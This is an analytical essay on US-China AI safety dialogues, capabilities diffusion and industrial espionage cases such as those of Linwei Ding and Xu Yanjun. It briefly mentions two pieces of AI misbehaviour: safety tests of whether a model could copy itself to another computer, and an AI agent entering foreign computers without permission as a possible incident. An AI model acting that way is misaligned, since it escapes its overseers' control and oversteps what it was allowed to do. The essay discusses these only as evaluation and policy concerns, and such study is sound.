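# Espionage fears, US-China technology competition and what AI researchers share across the border

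## The meetings and the claim that rivalry keeps them safe

Researchers in the United States and China, who build many of the world's most powerful AI systems, read each other's papers and go to the same conferences. A small number also meet in private to discuss how advanced AI might go badly wrong. Their governments treat AI as a contest, and Washington limits which chips American companies may sell to China. By May 2026 the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of an AI tool with Chinese founders, as TAG24 reported in *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

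A meeting between the two sides therefore carries an extra risk that someone may let slip how to build a more capable AI system and a listener may take that knowledge home to a rival. The spread of such knowledge from those who have it to those who do not is called capabilities diffusion. In October 2023 three researchers argued that safety meetings add little to it, partly because the rivalry itself makes people worry about espionage and watch what they say. The claim depends on self-restraint, meaning a researcher's own decision to withhold what they could lawfully say. How far it holds depends in part on who meets whom, and on what terms.

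### Kinds of meeting

Scientific conferences are the most open kind of meeting. Researchers present finished work to anyone who registers, and their papers usually become public too. Nobody represents a country, and most of the audience comes for the technical detail.

Diplomats sort the more deliberate meetings by how official they are. In Track I talks, officials speak for their governments. Track II talks bring together private individuals from countries on bad terms. These people may know others in government but speak only for themselves. In Track 1.5 talks, some officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside experts from outside government.

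In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) use "safety dialogue" for any event at which people from a range of countries talk about AI safety. They write mainly about one type, close to Track II, that deals with catastrophic risks from AI systems whose goals differ from those of their makers. The participants come from at least American and Chinese institutions, and none represent a government. Most have a technical background in AI, so they may well know things that a competitor would like to learn.

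Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants in unofficial meetings to have closer government ties on average than American ones. They cite the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops advanced models with central and municipal government money and arguably has no American equivalent. They do not think these ties are a reason to exclude Chinese researchers, but the ties may limit what those researchers can say and affect how others interpret their remarks.

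One series of such meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in October 2023. Its meetings bring together senior scientists from China and the West and usually end with a public statement. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows AI safety work in China, has counted several more dialogues between China and Western countries.

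The best-known forerunner of these meetings is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain together to discuss nuclear arms. Historians credit Pugwash with contributing to two arms control treaties. Its participants also suffered for the contact, and Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see researchers who attend such meetings as dealing with the enemy, which may harm their careers or credibility. Some observers thought Pugwash was too friendly to communism, while others thought it was too hostile, and the Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attack.

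Organisers often protect participants with the Chatham House rule, which lets anyone present use what they learn but not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues recommend the rule because people speak more freely when they will not be quoted by name, and because a good proposal can then spread without being tied to its author's reputation. They also suggest that organisers consider withholding some or all attendees' names from the public, though they think hiding the names from governments is neither possible nor desirable.

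The rule protects the speaker but does not make the content secret. A participant who hears a useful idea about training a model may take it home and use it, so long as they do not say where it came from. An organiser who wants to keep technical details from leaving the room, or from being discussed at all, needs a further agreement.

### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

The governments took up the subject later than the scientists did. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. According to TAG24, little further cooperation followed until 2026.

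In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" that would aim particularly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the two sides discuss chip exports in separate meetings, which might improve the atmosphere.

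The US and China held the first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations in September, according to China's commerce ministry as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They had already discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September session.

Xi then made a state visit to the US and met Trump at the White House on 24 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the outcome was a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a next round in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The American statement described much the same outcome but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the summit left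 open.

The incident channel still lacks details. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked who would sit at each end and whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) getting into computers in the other country without permission. He told VOA, for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He also expected the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

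The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". What they settled is harder to pin down:

- Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, as KJZZ noted in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
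- Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.
- The Chinese account promises more cooperation on AI in general terms, and The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, found no major breakthrough in it. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays from Xinhua.

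The rivalry continued during the summit. On the day the leaders met, a new American rule took effect that further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

Under the September agreement, officials were also to hold a round of the dialogue itself in November. UDN reported that the two sides had set it for the 27th, apparently of November, and that their teams had held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the dialogue should take up next, still said only that the round was set for that month. It is unconfirmed whether the officials then met or what they covered. Bessent's remarks about testing models before release are the best indication of what the American side wanted to discuss. The Caixin column similarly proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release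 a system.

How much either side could learn from the other depends partly on how far apart they are in AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, judged after the September summit that the United States still has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This was an overall judgement, not one based on a benchmark score or an estimated lead in months. McGuire thought that this kind of competition complicates any talks on cooperation, and that the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Kyle Chan of Brookings, by contrast, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more leeway to approve talks.

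Officials in these talks discuss hotlines, principles and testing practices, and the experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation. The people who know how to train a leading model are more likely to meet at conferences and unofficial dialogues, and the 2023 argument is about the unofficial dialogues.

### The argument of Guest, Aird and Heide

Guest and colleagues published their report with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, on 31 October 2023. It is a guide for people who organise, fund or chair safety dialogues. Most of it is practical advice drawn from past events such as Pugwash, handbooks on Track II diplomacy and their own knowledge of AI governance. They say their experience of safety dialogues is limited. One section lists ways a dialogue could do harm, including by spreading AI capabilities.

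They think the discussions could turn to technical details in two ways. Participants who do technical work may want to talk about it with each other. Or participants may find that they cannot discuss safety seriously without going into how particular systems work, because insights about making AI safe overlap so much with insights about making it more capable.

Diffusion could do harm in at least three ways. Institutions that fear it may keep their people from attending, which would deprive the dialogue of participants it needs. It could speed up progress at the frontier, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous systems. It could also increase the number of actors able to build very advanced AI, which would make agreement on safety measures harder and a reckless or malicious user more likely. However, the paper notes that the relationship between the pace of progress and safety is complicated,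 and that there are legitimate reasons to want broader access to advanced AI, such as concern about concentrated power.

Having set out the danger, they argue that organisers should not overstate it. Their reasoning takes up a single paragraph, and its steps are these:

1. A researcher who is willing to share an insight about capabilities can already do so, by publishing a paper or speaking at a conference.
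2. A researcher who thinks it wrong or unwise to share such insights will presumably hold to that view at a safety dialogue too. The motive may be safety, or it may be commercial: the secret may be worth money to his or her employer.
3. Where participants come from the United States and China, they might be especially careful, because people often see relations between the two countries in terms of technology competition and industrial espionage.
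4. So a safety dialogue adds little to the diffusion of capabilities.

A participant may still say something useful to a rival at a dialogue. The conclusion concerns the meeting's marginal effect, which is what spreads because the meeting took place and would not have spread by other routes. Suppose that an engineer has found a cheaper way to train a model. The meeting makes little difference to whether Chinese laboratories learn about it. If she is happy for others to know, she can publish it in a paper, which those laboratories can read whether or not she attends a dialogue. If she wants to keep it to herself, she won't disclose it in a paper or at a dialogue.

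The first two steps of the argument would apply equally to a dialogue between, say, Canadian and French researchers. The third adds that rivalry gives an American facing Chinese counterparts, or the reverse, a further reason to hold back, so a meeting between rivals might leak less information than one between friends. The paper words this cautiously, saying that the marginal effect "seems small", that unwilling researchers will "presumably" stay silent, and that participants from rival countries "might" take particular care.

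They also acknowledge in a footnote that diffusion could still occur when participants are willing to discuss an insight from their work that they have not yet shared in a paper or at a conference. The engineer may be two months from submitting her paper, or she may never have thought the trick worth writing up. She has no objection to explaining it, and a dialogue may be the first place where anyone asks her to.

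## What can leak in a conversation

The engineer with the unpublished trick could give away two kinds of information over dinner. If she explains the trick, her listener learns something about how to build a better model. If she only mentions that her company's unreleased model finds security flaws that human experts miss, he learns how far the company has got, but not how to catch up.

Explaining the trick is capabilities diffusion, the spread of knowledge about how to build more capable systems of any kind. The remark about the unreleased model is unintended capabilities disclosure, which reveals how capable a developer's systems are, against the developer's wishes, without revealing how to build them. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, draw this distinction for unofficial meetings between Americans and Chinese. They call diffusion "proliferation" and apply both terms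 only to capabilities that are offensive, such as carrying out cyber attacks, or dual-use (serving both civilian and military ends), such as writing sophisticated code.

Whether a disclosure counts as unintended depends on whose intention matters. A government may choose to tell a rival what its systems can do, for instance under an arms control agreement, which is not a leak. But if a participant at a dialogue deliberately tells a counterpart the same thing, hoping to build trust, when the government wanted it kept quiet, Guest and Williams count that as unintended disclosure. They add that companies may have the same worry about their employees.

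In a conversation, people share what they know deliberately or by accident, and only those present hear it. Publication is deliberate and reaches everyone at about the same time, while theft takes knowledge without the holder's consent.

### Why either leak might matter

Guest and colleagues feared three harms from diffusion, each of which would come about differently. An institution may keep its people at home because it fears a leak, even if nothing leaks. Progress at the frontier speeds up only if the insight reaches someone working there who lacks it. The number of actors able to build dangerous systems grows when the insight reaches someone further behind. Guest and Williams add that diffusion may narrow the gap between competitors, which may make them race harder and spend less on safety.

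But concentrated power is also a worry. If only one company or country can build the most advanced systems, everyone else may end up at its mercy, and a leak that narrows its lead might do some good. Slower progress isn't clearly safer either. Guest and colleagues point out that a slowdown might mostly hold back the careful developers, or leave less time for safety work when it would be most useful.

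Unintended disclosure does harm differently, by changing how a rival acts. A rival who learns that a country has excellent AI-enabled cyber defences may put more money into attack, or look for ways to compete outside cyber altogether. One who learns that the AI systems running a power grid are fragile knows what to target. A rival who becomes certain of the other side's capabilities may also act more boldly.

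It is less clear whether disclosure makes two countries race harder. A country that overestimates its rival may race against capabilities that don't exist, and accurate information would correct this. But a participant who hints at an impressive secret project could cause such an overestimate, since nobody in the room can check the claim. Guest and Williams cite two formal models with different results. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, more disclosure is more dangerous. In a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this is true only when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of developing the technology first. Both models treat a developer as a single actor that maximises expected utility, but few companies behave this way. Guest and Williams therefore think national security is a stronger reason than racing to worry about disclosure.

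Participants can disclose a capability without mentioning it, even if they avoid every technical detail. If someone says that his company has started testing its models for help with a particular kind of attack, others may conclude that the models can plausibly provide that help. A company that suddenly tightens its safety measures may seem to have built something that needs them. If the American participants in a general discussion of catastrophe mostly talk about cyber attacks, their counterparts may infer, perhaps wrongly, that American systems have become better at such attacks.

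### Sorting knowledge by how well speech conveys it

Diffusion covers everything from a single fact to a laboratory's entire stock of files. People can easily share some of this in conversation, but some of it can't be shared that way at all.

| What the speaker has | Example | What a listener can take away |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that something works | Models get much better at mathematics if they have longer to think | Nearly all of it, in one sentence |
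| Knowledge of which directions failed | "We spent a year on that and gave up" | The outcome, though often not the reason |
| The idea behind a method | Reward a model only when its final answer is correct | The outline, in a few minutes |
| The exact recipe | The mix of training data, the settings, the order of the stages | Fragments, because there is too much to remember |
| Tacit knowledge | A feel for when a training run is starting to go wrong | Little, unless the two work together |
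| Weights, code and data | The files that make up a trained model and the material behind it | None |

How easily something can be passed on in conversation is a poor guide to its value. A single sentence may persuade a laboratory to put its best people on a problem it had ignored, while a long list of settings may be useless to anyone with a different computer cluster. The boundaries between these categories are also loose. One crucial setting from a recipe may fit into a sentence, and a good description may convey some of the knowledge that seemed tacit.

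### The fact that something works

Knowing that a difficult thing is possible helps a great deal in doing it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2000) quotes a physicist whose laboratory regularly built helium-neon lasers. Lining one up took so much patience that nobody would have believed it could work unless they had heard that it did. "Once you know it will go you can do it," the physicist said. Without that knowledge, a team whose attempts fail can't tell whether to keep trying or give up.

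Governments have reasoned similarly about much larger projects. Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a chapter on nuclear weapons written with Graham Spinardi, describes a feeling in post-war France that only a superpower could build an atomic bomb. Britain's successful test in 1952 undermined that belief, and two years later the French government committed itself to a programme. The test gave France evidence that a country of its size could build a bomb, without giving it a design.

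A recent case in AI began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. In the post *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. It also said that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the attempts. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

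On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek also released the model's weights and a paper about its training. The company reported that it had rewarded one of its existing models for correct final answers to problems with checkable solutions. This alone raised an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71% on an American mathematics contest. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with training on worked examples and added further stages later.

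So 130 days were enough for DeepSeek, given where it stood in September, but we can't tell from the interval how much OpenAI's disclosures helped. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and may already have been well on its way. OpenAI later said it had evidence of distillation, meaning that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which could also have helped. The disclosures were also public, so the case is not direct evidence about private conversation.

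It does suggest a limit on how much a private remark could have added. If an OpenAI researcher had let slip the same facts at a safety dialogue in March 2024, her listeners would have had a head start of at most six months, because OpenAI made them public in September. A company that sells a model can't hide for long that it works. For this kind of knowledge, a meeting makes more difference the longer the developer would otherwise have kept quiet, so the effect grows if developers keep their strongest models in-house for longer.

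### Dead ends and good guesses

A seemingly harmless remark like "We stopped working on that" may save a listener months of work. Published papers mostly report successes, so other laboratories may never learn which ideas a competitor tried and dropped. But the remark doesn't explain why the team stopped. The team may have failed, run short of computing power, solved the problem, or moved the work to a group that no longer talks about it, so a listener who drops the idea too may be giving up a good one.

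An account of a failure has to include some reasons to be useful. DeepSeek's R1 paper, which is free to read, describes two approaches that did not work, explains the difficulties, and cautions that these failures do not prove the approaches hopeless. A private remark about a failed approach adds something only if the developer has not published the failure, or if the speaker explains it better than the published account does.

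Knowing which route succeeded can also allow people to ignore others. After the war, it was publicly known that the Americans had built two kinds of working bomb, one from uranium and one from plutonium. Later programmes could therefore concentrate on one material and one design. According to MacKenzie, this considerably helped the early Soviet project, which could start with plutonium without having to develop uranium separation equally fast.

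A listener who has already narrowed down the possibilities may learn what he needs from the other person's reaction, even if she says nothing. Suppose his laboratory has eight equally likely guesses about how a rival trained its model. Exactly one is right, and each takes a team two months to test. Testing them one at a time in random order would take 4.5 tests on average, or nine months. If he mentions the right guess to the rival's engineer and her raised eyebrow confirms it, the team needs one test, or two months. If her reaction only rules out half of the guesses, the team needs 2.5 tests on average, or five months.

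These numbers are hypothetical, and a raised eyebrow is poor evidence, since she may be surprised at how far off he is. The slip also helps a listener only if the right guess was already on his list. But it matters for the argument about rivalry, because self-restraint applies to what researchers choose to say, not to their involuntary reactions. A researcher who is determined to share nothing can still give away which of a competitor's guesses is right.

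### Safety methods that also make models more useful

Sometimes the subject of the meeting is sensitive. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers of the kind they prefer. This makes the model easier to steer, which reduces some risks, but it also makes the model more useful to whoever runs it, and that might be a rival's army.

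A capability externality is a gain in power or usefulness that comes as a side effect of a safety technique. Guest and Williams give human feedback as an example of how a safety dialogue could spread capabilities. Sharing an unpublished insight about this technique makes a rival's systems less accident-prone, but it also makes the rival stronger.

Explaining the basic idea of human feedback would reveal nothing new, since researchers published it years ago. But a conversation could still leak refinements that a developer has kept to itself, such as better ways of improving the feedback that people give during training. These refinements are part of the recipe in the table. A listener whose company already uses the basic method could put them to use quickly.

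Other safety research may help capabilities less directly:

- Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, seems to have contributed to methods that let models handle longer texts.
- Researchers who test whether a model could copy itself to another computer have to work out how to get the best from a model acting on its own. Anyone who wants to build better AI agents could use what they learn.
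- Testers often prompt or further train a model to bring out a dangerous ability, so a detailed account of the test may also explain how to obtain the ability.

The last case can involve disclosure as well as diffusion. Some testing advice applies only to models above a certain capability level, so someone who offers it from experience implies that their company has such a model.

Guest and Williams think some areas of safety research carry little of this risk, but they expect many technical safety insights to contribute to proliferation at least somewhat. This is a problem for the argument in the 2023 report, which assumes that a researcher who objects to spreading capabilities will hold back at a dialogue. He can do that only if he recognises that what he is about to say is a capabilities insight. If he developed it to make models safer and came to the meeting to discuss safety, he may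 think of it only as safety advice. Fear of industrial espionage might make him more suspicious of the question, but it won't help him recognise which parts of his answer are useful for other purposes.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge, which its holder cannot fully write down, is harder to give away, even deliberately. It passes mainly through working together. Collins followed a case in physics where several well-equipped laboratories were held up for years, partly because they lacked it.

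The case concerned the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Vibrations die away slowly in a crystal with a high Q. Physicists wanted high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had claimed to measure values of up to 400 million in sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million.

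In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, then a Moscow scientist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, worked for a week in Glasgow. They still did not measure a high Q. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it up. The best Q they got was around 20 million. When they told Chekhov, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned the following summer with another piece, and in June 1999, after another week's work, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

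The hard part was hanging the crystal so that as little energy as possible escaped through its support. By watching Chekhov, the Glasgow group learned to use fine Chinese silk instead of steel piano wire, keep the thread very short, and grease it lightly with lard or with grease from behind the experimenter's ear. They also learned to spend only half as long pumping out the air in trial runs, so they could do more of them. Above all, they said, they learned patience. They had tended to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning, but Chekhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

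Chekhov could have conveyed much of this in a letter. Collins gives several reasons why knowledge may need personal contact, and only some involve a limit on what words can express. An expert may be hiding a trick, or may have had no room for it in a paper. Or he may not realise that the other person needs to hear it, and the other person may not know to ask. The length of the thread and the pumping time were of this sort. Other things, such as the right amount of grease, have to be shown. Others are habits that one person picks up from another without either noticing that they matter. And people exercise some abilities, like speaking their native language grammatically, without knowing how they do it.

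People may therefore be able to pass on more know-how in conversation than the word "tacit" suggests. Two engineers who have struggled with the same kind of training run probably know what to ask each other, and they can also say how hard something was. Collins thought this information so useful that he wanted scientists to put it in their papers, for example that a first success took 17 months and around 165 runs. An AI researcher could mention similar figures over coffee, and a listener who was about to give up after twenty failed runs might carry on.

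The Glasgow scientists also came to trust the Russian claim within a few days of arriving in Moscow. They had not seen a high reading there, but they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. That trust kept them going through months of failure. Guest and colleagues advise organisers of safety dialogues to build high trust between participants, including through social events. This is sensible advice for a dialogue, but participants who trust each other will also take a passing remark about what works more seriously than they would if it came from a stranger.

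An Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire, so working together was not the only way to succeed. But the Glasgow route needed long days in a laboratory. On one of Chekhov's visits, he and the Glasgow group spent 90 hours there in a week. Few safety dialogues offer such extended laboratory work, and none involve training a large model between sessions.

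The history of nuclear weapons suggests that even excellent documents may leave much of the work to do. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that the skills of experienced designers are crucial to building a bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. The British needed five years, although they had sent more than twenty people to work at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and some of them later helped to write a manual from memory.

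These times are weak evidence about know-how by itself, as MacKenzie acknowledges. Both countries also had to produce the plutonium, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. The pattern was different for the hydrogen bomb, since three of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen weapons did so faster than it had. Tacit knowledge may matter more for building the first weapon than for improving on it.

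AI may depend less on hands-on know-how than either of these cases. A training run happens on computers, and a developer who publishes code and settings lets others repeat much of the procedure without a visit. In weapons work, too, machines that anyone could buy took over tasks that once needed skilled hands. But Iraq bought much of the equipment for a bomb and still had too few people who could use it well. An AI laboratory with published code may likewise struggle to fix problems that arise when it trains a larger model on different hardware. It would gain more from hiring an engineer who has fixed such problems than from meeting one at a two-day dialogue.

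### Weights, code and data

A model's weights, which may run to hundreds of billions of numbers, are too large to pass on in conversation, and so are its code and training data. A conversation can still help someone steal them. Guest and Williams warn that detailed information about how a developer secures its weights could help a listener, or an organisation linked to one, get around the defences. Learning which colleague has access to the files and is unhappy at work might also be enough to help a thief.

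## Espionage cases and what they show about meetings

Industrial espionage means obtaining another organisation's secret technical or commercial knowledge by theft, deception or bribery, with or without government backing. To steal a developer's files, a thief needs help from someone with access or a way to break in from outside. Guest and colleagues thought that fear of espionage might make American and Chinese researchers careful with each other. Court records give some idea of how the theft happens and how much conversations between scientists contribute to it.

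### Two offences, and what falls outside them

American federal law has two main offences for taking trade secrets. Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of the criminal code, means taking a secret for the economic benefit of anyone except its owner, knowing or intending that this will harm the owner. Economic espionage, under section 1831, means taking a secret knowing or intending that this will benefit a foreign government. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) gives the maximum prison terms as 10 years for theft and 15 for espionage. Attempting or conspiring to commit either offence is also a crime, so a person can go to prison without having obtained a secret.

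Information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it and it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) include intangible information, so a secret doesn't have to be in a file. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) forbids communicating a secret without permission as well as copying it. An engineer who explains her employer's secret method to a rival over coffee can therefore be committing a crime if she has the intent the law requires.

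The law also defines foreign government broadly, to include any institution, association or company that a foreign state substantially owns, controls or sponsors. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which builds models with state money, might well qualify. If so, an American who knowingly gave a trade secret to a researcher there could face the heavier charge, even if neither had ever met an intelligence officer.

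Rivals also learn from each other in ways that are lawful, or that are hard to place:

| How the knowledge reaches a rival | How American law treats it |
|---|---|
| An engineer copies her employer's secret files to start a competing company | Theft of trade secrets |
| She copies them knowing that this will benefit a foreign government | Economic espionage |
| A man with a false name and job gets her to explain a secret over dinner | He may be guilty of either offence, since he used deception |
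| A competitor who gives his real name asks the same question, and she answers | It depends on what each of them knew and intended; she may also have broken her contract |
| The competitor hires her for her general skill | Lawful, if she leaves her old employer's secrets behind |
| The competitor reads her papers, takes her product apart or works out the method alone | Lawful |

Both men at dinner are practising elicitation, which means drawing sensitive information out of someone in seemingly ordinary conversation. It leaves no copied files behind, and the engineer may never realise it happened. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the intent requirements for trade secret theft would seem to protect someone who acquires a secret innocently or by accident. So a participant at a safety dialogue has probably committed no crime just by being there when someone else says too much.

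### Copying from the inside

The best-known AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

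Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account. It described the hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models: its custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a special network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Accounts of the case differ on the number of files, from over 500 to over 14,000. Prosecutors treated 105 documents as trade secrets.

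Prosecutors told the jury that he got round Google's monitoring by pasting text and diagrams into the notes application on his work laptop and exporting the notes from there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Meanwhile, in mid-2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors that it could replicate Google's supercomputing platform. He also asked a former intern to swipe his badge at Google while he was in China.

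Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Google cut off Ding's network access after learning that he had given a public talk to potential investors at a conference in China in late 2023. The talk exposed him, but he had finished uploading the documents months earlier.

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, and the company labelled its files so inconsistently that "Confidential" appeared on a cartoon. Google had already described much of the technology in patents. The lawyers also compared each document to one piece of a puzzle, worth little without the billions Google had spent on its infrastructure. They said Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Prosecutors replied that the files would have let him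 skip large parts of the design process. The jury sided with the prosecutors after three hours.

In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned Ding's seven economic espionage convictions, acquitting him on those counts, but let the theft convictions stand. He had ruled earlier that economic espionage does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors still had to prove what Ding knew or intended when he took the files. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial linked Ding's Chinese colleagues to the Chinese government. The evidence suggesting that Ding wanted to make money from that government dated only from the last months of 2023, after the copying in question was over. He applied to a government talent programme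 in Shanghai during that later period.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months too lenient for a systematic and brazen theft. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. By October both sides were appealing. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging his conviction.

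On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other companies, including MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor that it accused of funding Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

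Ding's case offers little reason to fear a safety dialogue. He took thousands of pages of detailed designs, which people can't pass on in conversation, and he had access to them as an employee. The case also doesn't show how much such files would help a competitor. His lawyers told the court that Zhisuan is defunct, and if they were right that he never passed the files on, nobody has tried to build anything from them.

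### A lecture invitation from an intelligence officer

Xu Yanjun worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service, and his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. He did much of it by inviting people to give talks. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Xu* (2024), a federal appeals court's opinion in his case, describes how he approached David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation who specialised in fan blades made of composite materials:

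1. In March 2017 a man calling himself Chen Feng contacted Zheng on LinkedIn. He claimed to run the international exchange office at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and he invited Zheng to give a presentation there.
2. Chen offered to cover the travel costs and suggested composite materials in aircraft engines as the topic. Zheng agreed to speak in May, when he would be visiting family in China anyway. He said that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation.
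3. Before he left, Zheng downloaded five GE training documents to his own computer without permission. American export rules covered all five.
4. In China, Chen introduced him to Xu, who was using the name Qu Hui. Xu often posed as a director of a provincial science association.
5. After the talk Chen gave Zheng $3,500, which Zheng understood to come from Xu. Xu then invited him to come back and give more talks whenever he liked.
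6. The FBI interviewed Zheng in November 2017 and persuaded him to cooperate. On its instructions he told Xu that he would be in Europe the following spring. Xu asked him to bring his work computer and to copy its files onto a portable drive beforehand.

Xu travelled to Belgium to meet him and was arrested there in April 2018. He was carrying blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes. Investigators also recovered a photograph of a handwritten note with detailed questions and a diagram about GE's fan blades. A jury convicted Xu of attempted economic espionage, attempted theft and two counts of conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years. He served only part of the sentence, because Joe Biden granted him clemency in a prisoner exchange in November 2024 (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*).

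Zheng was one of many experts whom Xu and his colleagues invited from several foreign aviation companies between 2013 and 2018. The experts generally had connections to China. Before each visit, engineers from Chinese state companies or the Nanjing university met Xu to learn which technology he wanted. They met the visitor during the trip, and afterwards they judged how useful the information was and what to ask next. A question from one of these engineers would have looked like ordinary scientific curiosity to the speaker.

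Such preparation makes elicitation more effective. Someone who arrives with a list of detailed questions already knows what he is missing and may need only a short answer. An alert speaker can also learn from the questions where the other side is stuck.

The case also casts some doubt on whether knowing about the rivalry will make researchers careful. Zheng said the right thing about proprietary information and mentioned that he had to sign an agreement restricting what he could discuss. But he took the documents with him, and Xu later told him that the files he had provided earlier contained "pretty good stuff". A participant's promise at the start of a meeting not to discuss confidential work is therefore weak evidence that he won't.

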